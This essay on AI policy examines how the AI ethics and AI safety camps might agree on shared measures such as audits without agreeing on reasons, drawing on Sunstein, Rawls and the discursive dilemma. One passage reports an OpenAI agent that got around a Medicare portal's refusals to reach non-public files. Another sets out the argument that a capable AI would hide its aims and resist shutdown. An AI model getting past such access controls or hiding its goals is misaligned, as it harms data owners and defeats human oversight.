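# Agreeing on AI policy measures without agreeing on the reasons for them

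## The near-term and long-term outlooks on AI policy

AI policy is the laws, regulations and voluntary rules that governments and companies use to try to steer artificial intelligence. People who work on it disagree about what it should address first. Those with the near-term outlook prioritize harms already occurring, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud and job loss. Those with the long-term outlook prioritize catastrophe from more capable AI, whenever that may come. The near-term outlook has its own research field, AI ethics, as does the long-term outlook, AI safety. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was new to the subject in 2022, had thought the two names meant nearly the same thing, then learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) quotes this remark in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and considers it exaggerated,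 but truer than one might wish.

Still, people of both outlooks often support the same concrete rule or project, sometimes for the same reasons and sometimes for different ones. Such a rule or project is a shared measure. Transparency rules, audits and standards are the usual candidates.

A transparency rule requires a developer or user of AI to disclose specified information to the public, a regulator or the people affected, much as food rules require ingredient lists. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) mentions an AI example, California's bot law, which requires automated systems to identify themselves. An audit is an independent examination of an AI system or company against stated criteria, similar to an outside accountant's review of a firm's books. A standard is an agreed technical document that sets out how to measure, manage or build something. A4 paper fits A4 printers because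 manufacturers follow a standard. An auditor needs criteria, which a standard can supply, and information, which a transparency rule can make developers or users disclose.

### What each outlook asks for

In March 2023, the research institute DAIR (2023) published a short statement of the near-term outlook. Its authors had earlier written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They listed three ongoing harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that profit a handful of firms; synthetic media spreads, reproducing oppression and damaging the supply of reliable information; and power becomes concentrated in a few hands. They also named some of the people affected, including immigrants who face automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the outputs of AI systems, and artists whose work companies have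 taken.

They think companies and people cause harm by building and deploying AI systems, so the law should regulate what companies do. They wanted organisations to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models. They also wanted it always to be clear when someone is looking at synthetic media, and builders to be accountable for what their products put out. This position is appealing because its holders can point to particular victims, who tend to have little power to object, and nobody has to accept a forecast to help them. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", put it more sharply in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

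Häggström's version of the case for the long-term outlook starts from the premise that people can build a machine vastly better than any human at the skills needed to take control of the world, and may do so fairly soon. Unless its developers make sure that its goals match human values, the machine may pursue other goals instead. Nearly any goal gives a capable system reason to keep itself running, gather resources and, while it is still weak, hide its aims. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour later, which matters a lot for policy. Häggström found in 2024 that no one had a convincing plan for getting the goals right, and he noted a growing feeling in the field that technical work would not be enough without a brake on capabilities.

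The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) for developers to pause or substantially slow work on the most advanced models, ideally across the whole industry, and for an international agreement to follow. The group worries about theft as well as loss of control. It thinks that if a US company trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model.

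### Reconciliation and a quarrel

Academics made the first attempts to reconcile the two sides. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and traced the split to the field's history. Early researchers had predicted human-level machines, but the predictions failed, and most of the field turned to narrow, practical systems and grew embarrassed by grand claims. In the 2010s, machine learning began to work much better, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made grand claims respectable again. A backlash followed. Baum proposed uniting everyone who wants AI to benefit society, in opposition to those who pursue it for intellectual merit alone. He thought policy on present-day AI would serve both factions, partly because it would bring people who understand the technology into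 government before the harder problems arrived.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) similarly argued that both sides could benefit, since policies and collaborations begun now could shape long-term outcomes, and people working on privacy or bias could use the long-term side's forecasting and contingency work. Stix and Maas went on to propose a method, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure without having to agree on the reasons for it.

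A quarrel still broke out in March 2023. In the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it was not calling for a ban on AI research or on products already in use. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter.

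The drafters had made some effort to address both outlooks. *Using AI to cheat* (Coyne, 2023) reproduces their questions, which cover propaganda and the loss of fulfilling jobs as well as nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. "Stochastic Parrots" was cited in the letter, but its authors, in the statement described above, dismissed much of the letter as "fearmongering and AI hype". They also called longtermism, the moral view they saw behind it, a dangerous ideology. Longtermism holds, roughly, that people in the far future count as much as people alive now. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters and that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant.

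Still, the same reply endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, including systems for tracing and watermarking synthetic media, which its authors noted they had proposed themselves in 2021. They objected mostly to the reasons offered and the people offering them.

### Why the labels are crude

"Near-term" and "long-term" sound like positions on a calendar. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the definitions in use and found four different things tangled together:

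- Capabilities: whether to study today's AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects on society or effects much further off.
- Certainty: whether to work on problems that are well understood or on speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to work on harms of every size or to give priority to the very large.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree, but only the first two concern time. Certainty and extremity are closer to motives, and they conflict, because someone who wants to work on the largest possible harms usually has to accept speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension drives much of the division.

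Dividing AI policy into near-term and long-term camps hides questions that combine current capabilities with distant impacts, such as whether algorithmic systems now in use could entrench inequalities for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone, who placed most of their own research roughly in this area, thought the field had neglected it. The division also leads people to argue against positions their opponents don't hold. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey evidence that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was imminent. Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance.

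In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) add that every available label is loaded. "Near-term" can make people who work on discrimination look short-sighted, although discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" makes the people it describes seem farsighted. "Ethics" is misleading because longtermism is also an ethical view. "Safety", when it refers only to extinction, implies that biased policing software is not a safety issue for the people it affects.

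Their larger point is that there are more than two camps. Accelerationists, who want faster development, fit neither outlook, and neither do many open-source developers, security professionals, regulators and people outside the rich countries. People can also combine views from both outlooks, for example by thinking that extinction is a real possibility and that AI companies profit from talking about it. Bristow and colleagues find that the fields differ in their values, their academic culture and, above all, how likely they think it is that AI will escape control. They also find much in common, including support for many of the same policy proposals and a belief that technology companies usually do not take responsibility seriously. The labels are still useful as names for two sets of priorities, as long as readers don't infer a timetable from them.

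### When the long term is next year

Forecasts of the time until transformative AI have become much shorter. In 2024, Häggström wanted to abandon the terms "near-term" and "long-term". He recalled that the most respected forecast in 2020 had a median of three decades, and that by 2024 many estimates were under ten years.

Estimates have since shortened again. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than give it up and keep the best human researchers in the world. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at only 50%. A report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, influenced them most. It estimated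 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Others who share the outlook are more cautious about the date. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives the same milestone a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the consensus even among people who fear AI takeover is that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. But a few years is well within the period that ordinary legislation covers. Baum could describe the futurists of 2018 as people moved by the vast number of future lives, but someone who expects the danger in 2027 or 2030 only needs to care about people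 alive today.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have begun to do some of what AI safety researchers used to describe in theory. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it certain information. The agent got around the blocks and reached files that were not public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The government did not hear from OpenAI until 10 September, and the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The incident is hard to classify as only a near-term or only a long-term concern,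 because the harm has already happened, but a system that treats a refusal as an obstacle is also a small version of what people with the long-term outlook fear.

### What remains in dispute

Even if time no longer separates the two outlooks, their values still differ. Bristow and colleagues describe AI safety as broadly utilitarian, because it tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones. AI ethics tends to prioritize the worst off. Two people could therefore accept the same forecast and still choose different work. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that someone committed to helping the worst off is likely to work on AI and social justice whatever they think about uncertainty. Baum noted an irony in how people view racial bias in software that assesses criminal defendants in the United States. People oppose the bias because they think all lives count equally, but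 some futurists extend that principle to everyone who might ever live, and so treat the bias as a detail.

The outlooks also differ over evidence. Stix and Maas suggest that people disagree about how probable a harm must be to justify far-reaching action, and about which kinds of data or argument are admissible. One of their examples is whether the failures of present-day systems show on a small scale what may go wrong with advanced ones, or whether that is an unwarranted leap. The Medicare breach raises this question, and the facts of the case don't settle which answer should guide policy. A person with the long-term outlook will see an early case of an AI system getting past human restrictions. A person with the near-term outlook may see a company that let faulty software loose on public websites and told the government twelve weeks later, and will want that company held to account without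 any speculation about superintelligence.

More data would help with some of this, but companies hold most of it. Mother Jones reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence from what they published, calling it proprietary. OpenAI soon released richer data about its own models and found, on a similar measure, only a small increase in the rate of progress. To judge the forecasts for 2027, outsiders have to weigh a striking result from the Anthropic study, without its key evidence, against OpenAI's more modest finding about its own models.

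This raises the question of who should hold power. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors also agreed with the pause letter that such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders". They did not want academics who depend on Silicon Valley money to make them either, and argued in DAIR's statement that the people most affected by AI systems should have a say. They rejected the idea that society can only speed up or slow down an AI race, which they blamed on choices made for profit. Many people in AI safety think developers are caught in a competition that no single company can safely leave, so they seek industry-wide pauses and international agreements. To a critic, this looks like leaving the decisions to a small circle of governments, companies and experts. Bristow and colleagues also record the suspicion that talk of extinction helps large companies obtain rules that burden their smaller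 rivals.

Neither camp has much faith in companies policing themselves, though they disagree about who should be in charge instead. For now, companies keep much of the control. State laws and federal commitments on independent auditing are developing slowly, and organisations such as METR still get access only on the terms each company sets.

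## How people can agree on a measure and not on the reasons for it

People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and about who should have power over AI companies, can still vote for the same law. Legislators often do this on other subjects. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, the political theorist Christian List imagines a legislature deciding whether to protect a natural habitat. One member might want to protect it because it is beautiful, another because it is sacred, and others because it attracts tourists or because its plants might yield new drugs. They can pass the measure without deciding who is right, and it may be better if they don't try. An atheist who supported protecting the habitat might object if the law declared it part of God's creation.

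### Sunstein on agreeing about particulars

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, and his main example is the courtroom. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he writes that people in a legal dispute try to agree on a result and a fairly narrow explanation of it. They leave fundamental principles alone and offer no more theory than they need to decide the case. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

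Suppose a city fires a worker for writing to a newspaper about potholes. One judge thinks free speech matters because voters need information, and another because people have a right to express themselves. Both can sign an opinion holding that a public employer may not punish a worker for a letter about public affairs. That rule decides the case and helps with similar ones, without the judges having to settle why free speech matters.

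People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about cases. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but people still disagree about abortion. AI policy has many agreements like this. A company, a civil rights group and a safety researcher can all endorse "responsible AI" because the phrase commits none of them to anything in particular. Sunstein emphasizes agreement about particulars, which a shared measure needs because a company can only obey a rule that specifies what to do.

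Agreeing on a result without agreeing on the reasons is useful to courts. A panel of judges has limited time, may never agree about the foundations of morality, and has to decide anyway. The losing side also loses less, because the court rules against it in one case without declaring its whole outlook mistaken, and it may win next time. Sunstein credits these agreements with keeping societies stable and sees them as a way for people with different beliefs to show each other respect.

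In his Tanner Lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein extends the idea to democratic discussion. The lectures open with a passage from John Stuart Mill, who observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree about "secondary ends", and do so more than their quarrels over first principles would suggest. List reads Sunstein's account as covering only judicial decisions. That seems too narrow, since even the 1995 article mentions liberal democracy as a whole, though List is right that Sunstein elsewhere wants political decisions to rest on public deliberation.

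Sunstein also concedes that judges who decide case by case without a theory may treat similar cases differently without noticing. He grants that stability is usually good, but that less of it would be better when everyone has found their own reason to put up with an unjust arrangement. He also accepts that people eventually need to have the deeper argument.

### Rawls's test of stability

The philosopher John Rawls worked on a similar problem at the scale of whole societies. He thought that citizens of a free country will always hold incompatible religions and moral philosophies, and that a government could make them share one only through oppression. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argued that such a country could hold together from one generation to the next if each group endorsed the same political principles for reasons found in its own doctrine. One citizen supports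 basic liberties because her faith teaches toleration. Another has read Kant or Mill and thinks that people should direct their own lives. A third has no grand theory but thinks that these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

Sunstein's judges deal with disagreement by focusing on the particular case. Rawls takes the opposite approach, because he thinks deep conflict forces political philosophers to present their ideas of justice abstractly.

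An overlapping consensus differs from a modus vivendi, or truce. Rawls's example of a truce is a treaty between two hostile states. The negotiators look for terms that neither state would gain by breaking, and each state keeps the treaty out of self-interest, including its interest in a reputation for keeping treaties. But both are ready to pursue their goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

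Rawls proposes testing whether each group would still support the arrangement if that group became dominant. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century fail this test. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so either would have dropped toleration once dominant. The citizens in his model case pass because each supports the basic liberties on moral grounds that don't depend on how many people agree.

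The test is easy to apply to AI. A law could have auditors examine AI systems both for discrimination and for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and an election could then bring in a government whose advisers all hold the near-term outlook. The agreement was a truce if the new government dismisses the weapons tests as science fiction and repeals them, and more than a truce if it keeps them. It was also a truce if a government with the long-term outlook lets the discrimination tests lapse. Coalitions do change when power shifts, and anyone building one can run a rough version of the test beforehand by asking each side which parts of the law it would keep if it could write the whole law alone.

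Rawls doubted that utilitarians, who want to maximize total or average welfare, could always belong to a stable consensus, because restricting some people's liberties might be the best way to achieve their goal. He hoped, though, that they could find indirect reasons to belong. He also thought that when an argument depends on long, speculative calculations, people who stand to lose will distrust it, even if the person making it is sincere. Critics have similar objections to the long-term outlook, which Bristow and colleagues describe as broadly utilitarian. They can reasonably ask a coalition partner who will accept any policy that sufficiently lowers the chance of extinction what would stop them from trading away privacy when the calculations change. People with the long-term outlook can respond that someone who thinks talk of extinction is company hype has no obvious reason to keep funding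 extinction-related tests.

Still, a truce may be good enough. Rawls was writing about constitutions and basic rights, and he accepted that within a sound constitution, converging interests may often secure a working consensus. An audit law is ordinary legislation, so it doesn't need the kind of support that religious liberty does. Self-interest can also keep a bargain in place when power changes hands, if the winners expect to lose power again.

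People can also come to value an arrangement they first accepted as a truce. Rawls thought this had happened with toleration, which people accepted reluctantly after the Reformation because the alternative was endless civil war. Most people hold their doctrines loosely and haven't worked out everything that follows from them. Once they are used to an arrangement and value what it does, they may well adjust their doctrine if they later notice that the two conflict. But Rawls expected this to take generations, and people who expect dangerous AI in 2027 or 2030 don't think they have that long.

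### Stix and Maas's proposal for AI

Stix and Maas, who brought Sunstein's idea into AI policy, think it fits when two conditions hold. First, the disagreement, which can be about philosophy or scientific uncertainty, has to be fairly intractable, either because nobody is likely to settle it soon or because there isn't time to reason it through. Second, both sides have to share a practical problem that they urgently need to deal with.

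Stix and Maas's case for cooperating assumes that policymakers pay more attention to a united front than to scattered subgroups. If the two sides compete for officials' attention, each may damage the other's credibility, and officials may start to treat both as interest groups. Stix and Maas also worried in 2021 that the chance to shape policy was shrinking, because ways of talking about AI were becoming fixed and people who saw it as an arms race might organise faster.

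They admit that the two conditions contain judgments that other people could reject. Recent forecasts make this problem more obvious, because the decision to set theory aside depends partly on a person's theory. Someone who expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 thinks that action is extremely urgent. But that person also expects events to settle much of the factual dispute soon, so they can call it intractable only in the sense that the answer would come too late. Someone who thinks the forecast is hype sees no deadline and may prefer to keep arguing.

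Stix and Maas suggest four areas for cooperation:

- Norms for publishing AI research. Some people worry that criminals will exploit it or that language models will spread misinformation, and others worry about the open development of much more advanced systems.
- Military uses of AI. Activists, lawyers and institutions with both outlooks, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked together on this for years.
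- Public debate. AI-enabled disinformation makes it harder for a society to reach informed decisions, whichever danger it needs to decide about.
- Personal autonomy. People with the near-term outlook object to companies and governments that use AI to watch and nudge people. People with the long-term outlook also fear "value lock-in", in which one generation gets the technology to impose its values on the future indefinitely.

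Only the military example included a record of actual cooperation. The others are mostly subjects that both sides care about, and caring about the same subject doesn't mean they would vote for the same rule. Some of the joint research that Stix and Maas propose looks more immediately practical, such as studying whether companies fix a biased or unsafe product after someone names it publicly, and whether codes of ethics change what programmers do. Both sides need the answers and can look for them without changing their values.

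They expect four benefits: less public confusion, integrated proposals for policymakers, longer-lasting rules, and better coordination between fields such as health care, content moderation and the military, which often face versions of the same problem. Almost any agreement would bring the first two. The third is more distinctive. A law written only by people who expect rapid progress might assume capabilities that never arrive, and one written only by people who don't might be obsolete in two years. If both groups have to accept the text, they have a reason to write rules that work whether or not progress is rapid.

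Stix and Maas also describe three limits:

- Brittleness. Because the two sides haven't examined their differences, they don't know where their agreement ends. They may both support audits until an auditor finds something alarming and one side wants to stop the training run.
- Premature closure. They may settle on policy X when a longer conversation would have led both of them to prefer policy Y.
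- Vagueness. They may think that they have agreed on a policy when they have only agreed on a phrase, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development".

The two authors call vagueness the worst of both worlds, because people stop arguing about their principles and get no policy in return. They propose tying every agreement to something concrete, like a certification scheme with named safety tests. This seems right, but it makes the first problem harder to avoid, because people discover that they wanted the scheme for different reasons when they have to name the tests.

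### Three precedents

Stix and Maas give three historical cases to show that cooperation is beneficial. Experts quarrelled in one and worked together in the other two. The cases are less useful for judging whether people can work together for different reasons.

In 2003 the engineer Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in public about whether anyone could build molecular machines that assemble things atom by atom. Stix and Maas suggest that this division, amplified by popular science media, "may have contributed" to reducing nanotechnology to a caricature and losing a chance to get politicians interested in its responsible development. But Drexler and Smalley disagreed mostly about what was physically possible. There was no particular measure that both wanted for different reasons, so the case is only a warning about public feuds.

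At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists met to set standards for recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. This example looks more promising because Stix and Maas mention two concerns, the ethics of reshaping life and the danger of creating new infectious diseases, though they don't say that different participants held different ones. The organisers kept the wider ethical questions off the agenda, and the conference concentrated on laboratory safety, with stricter containment for experiments that looked more dangerous. The scientists could agree partly because they were discussing one shared reason. This is a slightly uncomfortable precedent for AI, since an organiser who copied it would have to choose which side's concerns to leave out.

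The third case is the scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s. They stayed in close agreement on concrete policy goals, built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. This is the most impressive example of influence of the three. But according to Stix and Maas, these scientists gave policymakers a new understanding of nuclear deterrence, roughly that if one side builds defences, the other will build more missiles to get through them. The scientists shared this theory, while people with the near-term and long-term outlooks have no shared theory.

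So none of the three cases clearly shows people agreeing on a measure for different reasons. They offer some support for the weaker claim that experts have more influence when they are united, but three selected cases can't establish much, and the missile scientists also had good connections. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Stix and Maas mention only in passing, is a better precedent because countries with very different religions and ideologies supported it. But its text is mostly abstract, and governments have argued ever since about what it requires.

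### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a legislature with three members votes on a specific measure, a law requiring audits of AI systems. The first member wants audits because of present harms and thinks fears of catastrophe are baseless. The second wants them to help prevent a catastrophe and thinks other laws already deal with present harms. The third accepts neither reason. All three agree that either reason, if sound, would be enough to justify audits.

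| | Do present harms justify audits? | Does the risk of catastrophe justify audits? | Should the law require audits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First legislator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second legislator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third legislator | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Audits win by two votes to one, but each reason for them loses by the same margin. Every legislator is consistent, but the majority positions are inconsistent with one another, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, describes the same structure among workers voting on whether to install a time clock, which one wants for productivity and another for reassurance that everyone is doing their share. List gives a more extreme version, in which the legislators support the habitat law unanimously but a majority rejects each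 reason for it.

A different voting procedure doesn't solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that when a group of three or more has to decide on several reasons, a conclusion and the logical link between them, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any combination of views that the members might hold, count every member equally, answer every question, apply the same rule to each question, and always give consistent answers. The group has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can vote only on the reasons and deduce the conclusion from them, but then the audits fail, although two of the three legislators want them. It can deliberate until the members' views are more alike, which List thinks sometimes works, depending on how far apart they were at first. Or it can vote on audits without voting on the reasons, which amounts to an incompletely theorized agreement.

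Suppose each member of a large legislature has a 40% chance of accepting each of two reasons for audits, independently of the other reason and of other members. Each reason loses by about 60 to 40, but only about 36% of members reject both (0.6 × 0.6), so audits pass with about 64%. List shows that with two reasons, this kind of split becomes nearly certain in a large group if the chance of accepting each reason is between 29% and 50%. With four reasons, the range starts at 16%. A coalition that keeps adding reasons can therefore pass a measure even though each reason is quite unpopular. The conflict disappears if one reason has majority support by itself.

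Real legislators' views aren't independent, and this can change the outcome of a vote. Audits would lose by 60 to 40 if the same 40% accepted both reasons, but would win with 80% if a different 40% accepted each one. Two camps therefore gain the most votes by joining forces when they reject each other's reasons.

After the vote, a regulator has to write the rules. It knows that it must require audits, but not whether the auditors should test for discrimination in hiring, for help with biological weapons, or for both. Drafters of real rules have the same dispute over which risks to cover. If the legislators vote on each test separately and all follow the reasons in the table, they reject both, and the law requires audits that test for nothing. Rawls saw a similar difficulty with principles of justice. He thought that agreeing on them was worthless without also agreeing on how to assess evidence,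 because otherwise nobody could tell whether an institution satisfied them.

Pettit thinks a group can't go on for long letting its members vote for whatever reasons they like, because its past decisions accumulate and limit what it can consistently decide next. A party that has promised lower taxes and more spending in some areas eventually has to cut something else. Similarly, a legislature that has required audits will have to decide who pays for them, what counts as failing and whether a failed system can stay on the market, and each answer depends on what the audits are for.

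He also objects on democratic grounds. People need to be able to challenge what a government does to them, and they can only do that if they know its reasons. A company that fails an audit will ask what harm the audit was meant to prevent, and so will a job applicant rejected by an audited system. If the legislature has no collective reason, nobody can give them a good answer. This should bother anyone who wants the people affected by AI to have more say. But an official reason may drive away half of the law's supporters, as with the atheist and the habitat.

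Pettit discusses a similar case, in which three judges have to decide whether a prisoner should get a retrial. One thinks that the police forced a confession, another thinks that the first court heard inadmissible evidence, and the third thinks neither happened. It seems wrong to refuse the retrial just because each ground loses by two to one. Pettit suggests that the judges could decide that their main aim is to avoid denying a retrial to someone who deserves one, and so dismiss a ground only if they all reject it.

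Legislators could adopt the same rule for audits. If their main aim is to avoid missing a serious harm, a danger stays on the auditors' list unless everyone rejects it. In the example, the auditors would test for both present harms and catastrophic ones. The first two legislators would each have to accept tests they think are unnecessary, and the companies would have to pay for both sets.

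## Deciding whether to seek agreement at all

A legislator who accepts tests she thinks are unnecessary in return for tests she wants is making an ordinary political bargain. Many people in AI ethics and AI safety would refuse to make one with each other. Some think the other side's ideas are harmful, and others think a test mild enough for both sides to accept won't prevent anything that matters. Even more people have never considered such a bargain, because they don't deal with the other side.

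### Four ways of dealing with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sort these attitudes into four modes, which differ in how directly people engage with the other field's positions and how far they combine its concerns with their own.

| Mode | Engages with the other side's positions | Combines both sides' concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No |
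| Disengagement | No | No |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Barely | Yes, side by side |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes |

In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other side. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter came close to this, although it endorsed some of the letter's recommendations. Confrontation can usefully expose whose evidence counts as authoritative, who gets to define "real" safety work and how money shapes the debate. It can also turn into accusations, as when critics impute malice to the founders of AI safety, or when people in AI safety dismiss ethics researchers as deniers of what AI can do.

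Disengaged researchers do their own work and leave the dispute to others. This is the most common mode, covering more than 95% of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified. It spares people divisive arguments and keeps their funding out of politics, but caricatures survive because nobody checks them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety built its own system for training, funding and publishing, partly because people who expect a breakthrough within two years don't want to spend that time writing for journals. This made their work faster, but young researchers can now get trained, funded and published without leaving the field's "ideological island".

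Compartmentalized coexistence is common in coalitions and standards meetings. Each side states its priorities, they divide the work ("you handle fairness, we handle alignment"), and nobody raises the difficult questions. The two sides can then present a united front to regulators without having settled anything. But they miss problems between their two areas. For example, methods for reducing toxic output from language models can bias the models against marginalized groups. If one team is responsible for toxic output and another for fairness, both may do their jobs and still miss this bias. Coexistence also makes it easy for each side to invoke the other's concerns to deflect criticism.

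Critical bridging requires people to map their disagreements and then work together on selected problems, for example through structured debates or jointly designed tests. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend it for research problems that the fields share. They don't claim that the two communities, or their worldviews, can or should merge, and they admit that bridging might dilute meaningful AI governance in some contexts. They leave out private funding and lobbying, which they say may be the main causes of confrontation. Kasirzadeh holds posts at both Google DeepMind and a university, which may matter to readers who suspect companies of steering this debate.

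Two camps can reach an incompletely theorized agreement by coexisting, where they sign without looking at each other's reasons, or by bridging, where they first find out how those reasons diverge. Bridging takes longer but makes the agreement less likely to break down.

### The case for cooperating

Stix and Maas's main argument for cooperation was that officials listen to a united front. The argument is stronger when a third party opposes regulation altogether. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out that when the public doesn't rank an issue among its important problems, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome. They expect this to favour the technology lobby in the United States, and they note that several new political funds aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI. A company that wants no rules only needs legislators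 to hear that AI ethics and AI safety experts can't agree on what the problem is.

The two camps can also draw on public concern about AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports an NBC News poll in which American voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Voters worry about job loss, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. All three relate to fears about losing control of AI, since a society that has handed its work and security to AI systems has less power to take decisions back. People in AI safety have historically worried that if they took up these everyday concerns, legislation would leave out extinction risk altogether. The article suggests that taking them up may instead be the way to get extinction risk onto the agenda.

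People focused on AI's near-term harms also have reasons to cooperate. People who fear catastrophe want access to company records, independent auditors and protection for whistleblowers. Investigators of discrimination have wanted the same measures for years, and a legislator's reasons for voting for them matter little to a rejected job applicant.

Apart from Stix and Maas's few historical examples, this case depends more on a plausible view of politics than on evidence. Cooperation also looks less attractive to someone who thinks the partner is part of the problem.

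### Refusing because of what the partner believes

Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, make the case for refusing in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They begin with harms AI is already causing: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that lets employers underpay workers. They argue that companies draw attention away from these harms by talking about extinction. Their example is the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in 2023, which hinted at theoretical catastrophes. They call these commitments toothless.

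Bender and Hanna also object to the evidence. They argue that policy should rest on science that other people can check, but much AI research comes from companies that keep their data secret. When OpenAI said that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, nobody outside the company could test the claim, because OpenAI would not describe the data. People who fear catastrophe then cite such reports. If Bender and Hanna are right, a scholar who joins a coalition with AI safety advocates lends the credibility of peer-reviewed work to company publicity.

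Timnit Gebru, another co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the movements they believe motivate the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They trace the values behind that attempt to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. As a result, they say, the movement produces systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, while its members use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

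This matters for coalitions even if nobody in them acts in bad faith. Suppose a law's stated purpose is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Regulators will hire people who understand that purpose, ask companies for evidence about it, and judge success by it. A company could satisfy them while still underpaying the workers who label its data. On this view, each shared measure strengthens a way of thinking in which present victims are a minor concern, and a few useful clauses about discrimination don't make up for that. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries, describing wealthy parties who want to minimize future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering.

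The argument from ideology is a weaker guide to whether the danger is real. The history of an idea can't settle whether a capable AI system would resist being switched off. Häggström thinks this factual question is the core of the dispute and complains that critics rarely engage with it. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all. People who expect dangerous AI soon don't need to be longtermists to fear it. Ideology does matter for trust, because a coalition has to decide who writes the definitions and who runs the new agency, and a partner's values are good evidence of what they will do with that power.

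Some of Bender and Hanna's technical argument has held up poorly. They compared language models to Magic 8 Balls and denied that the models could reason, which doesn't describe well an agent that gets around the blocks on a government health portal. Their point about secrecy has held up better, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's study show. Bender had not changed her mind about the companies by May 2026, when she told the BBC that their warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

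### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Häggström describes two possibilities, either of which could be true. If the attention and money available for AI's effects on society are fixed, then whatever AI safety gains, AI ethics loses. But if interest in AI safety makes people care more about the whole subject, the total grows, and AI ethics may end up with more of both. He also notes that ethics researchers often ask safety researchers to step back, while the reverse is rare.

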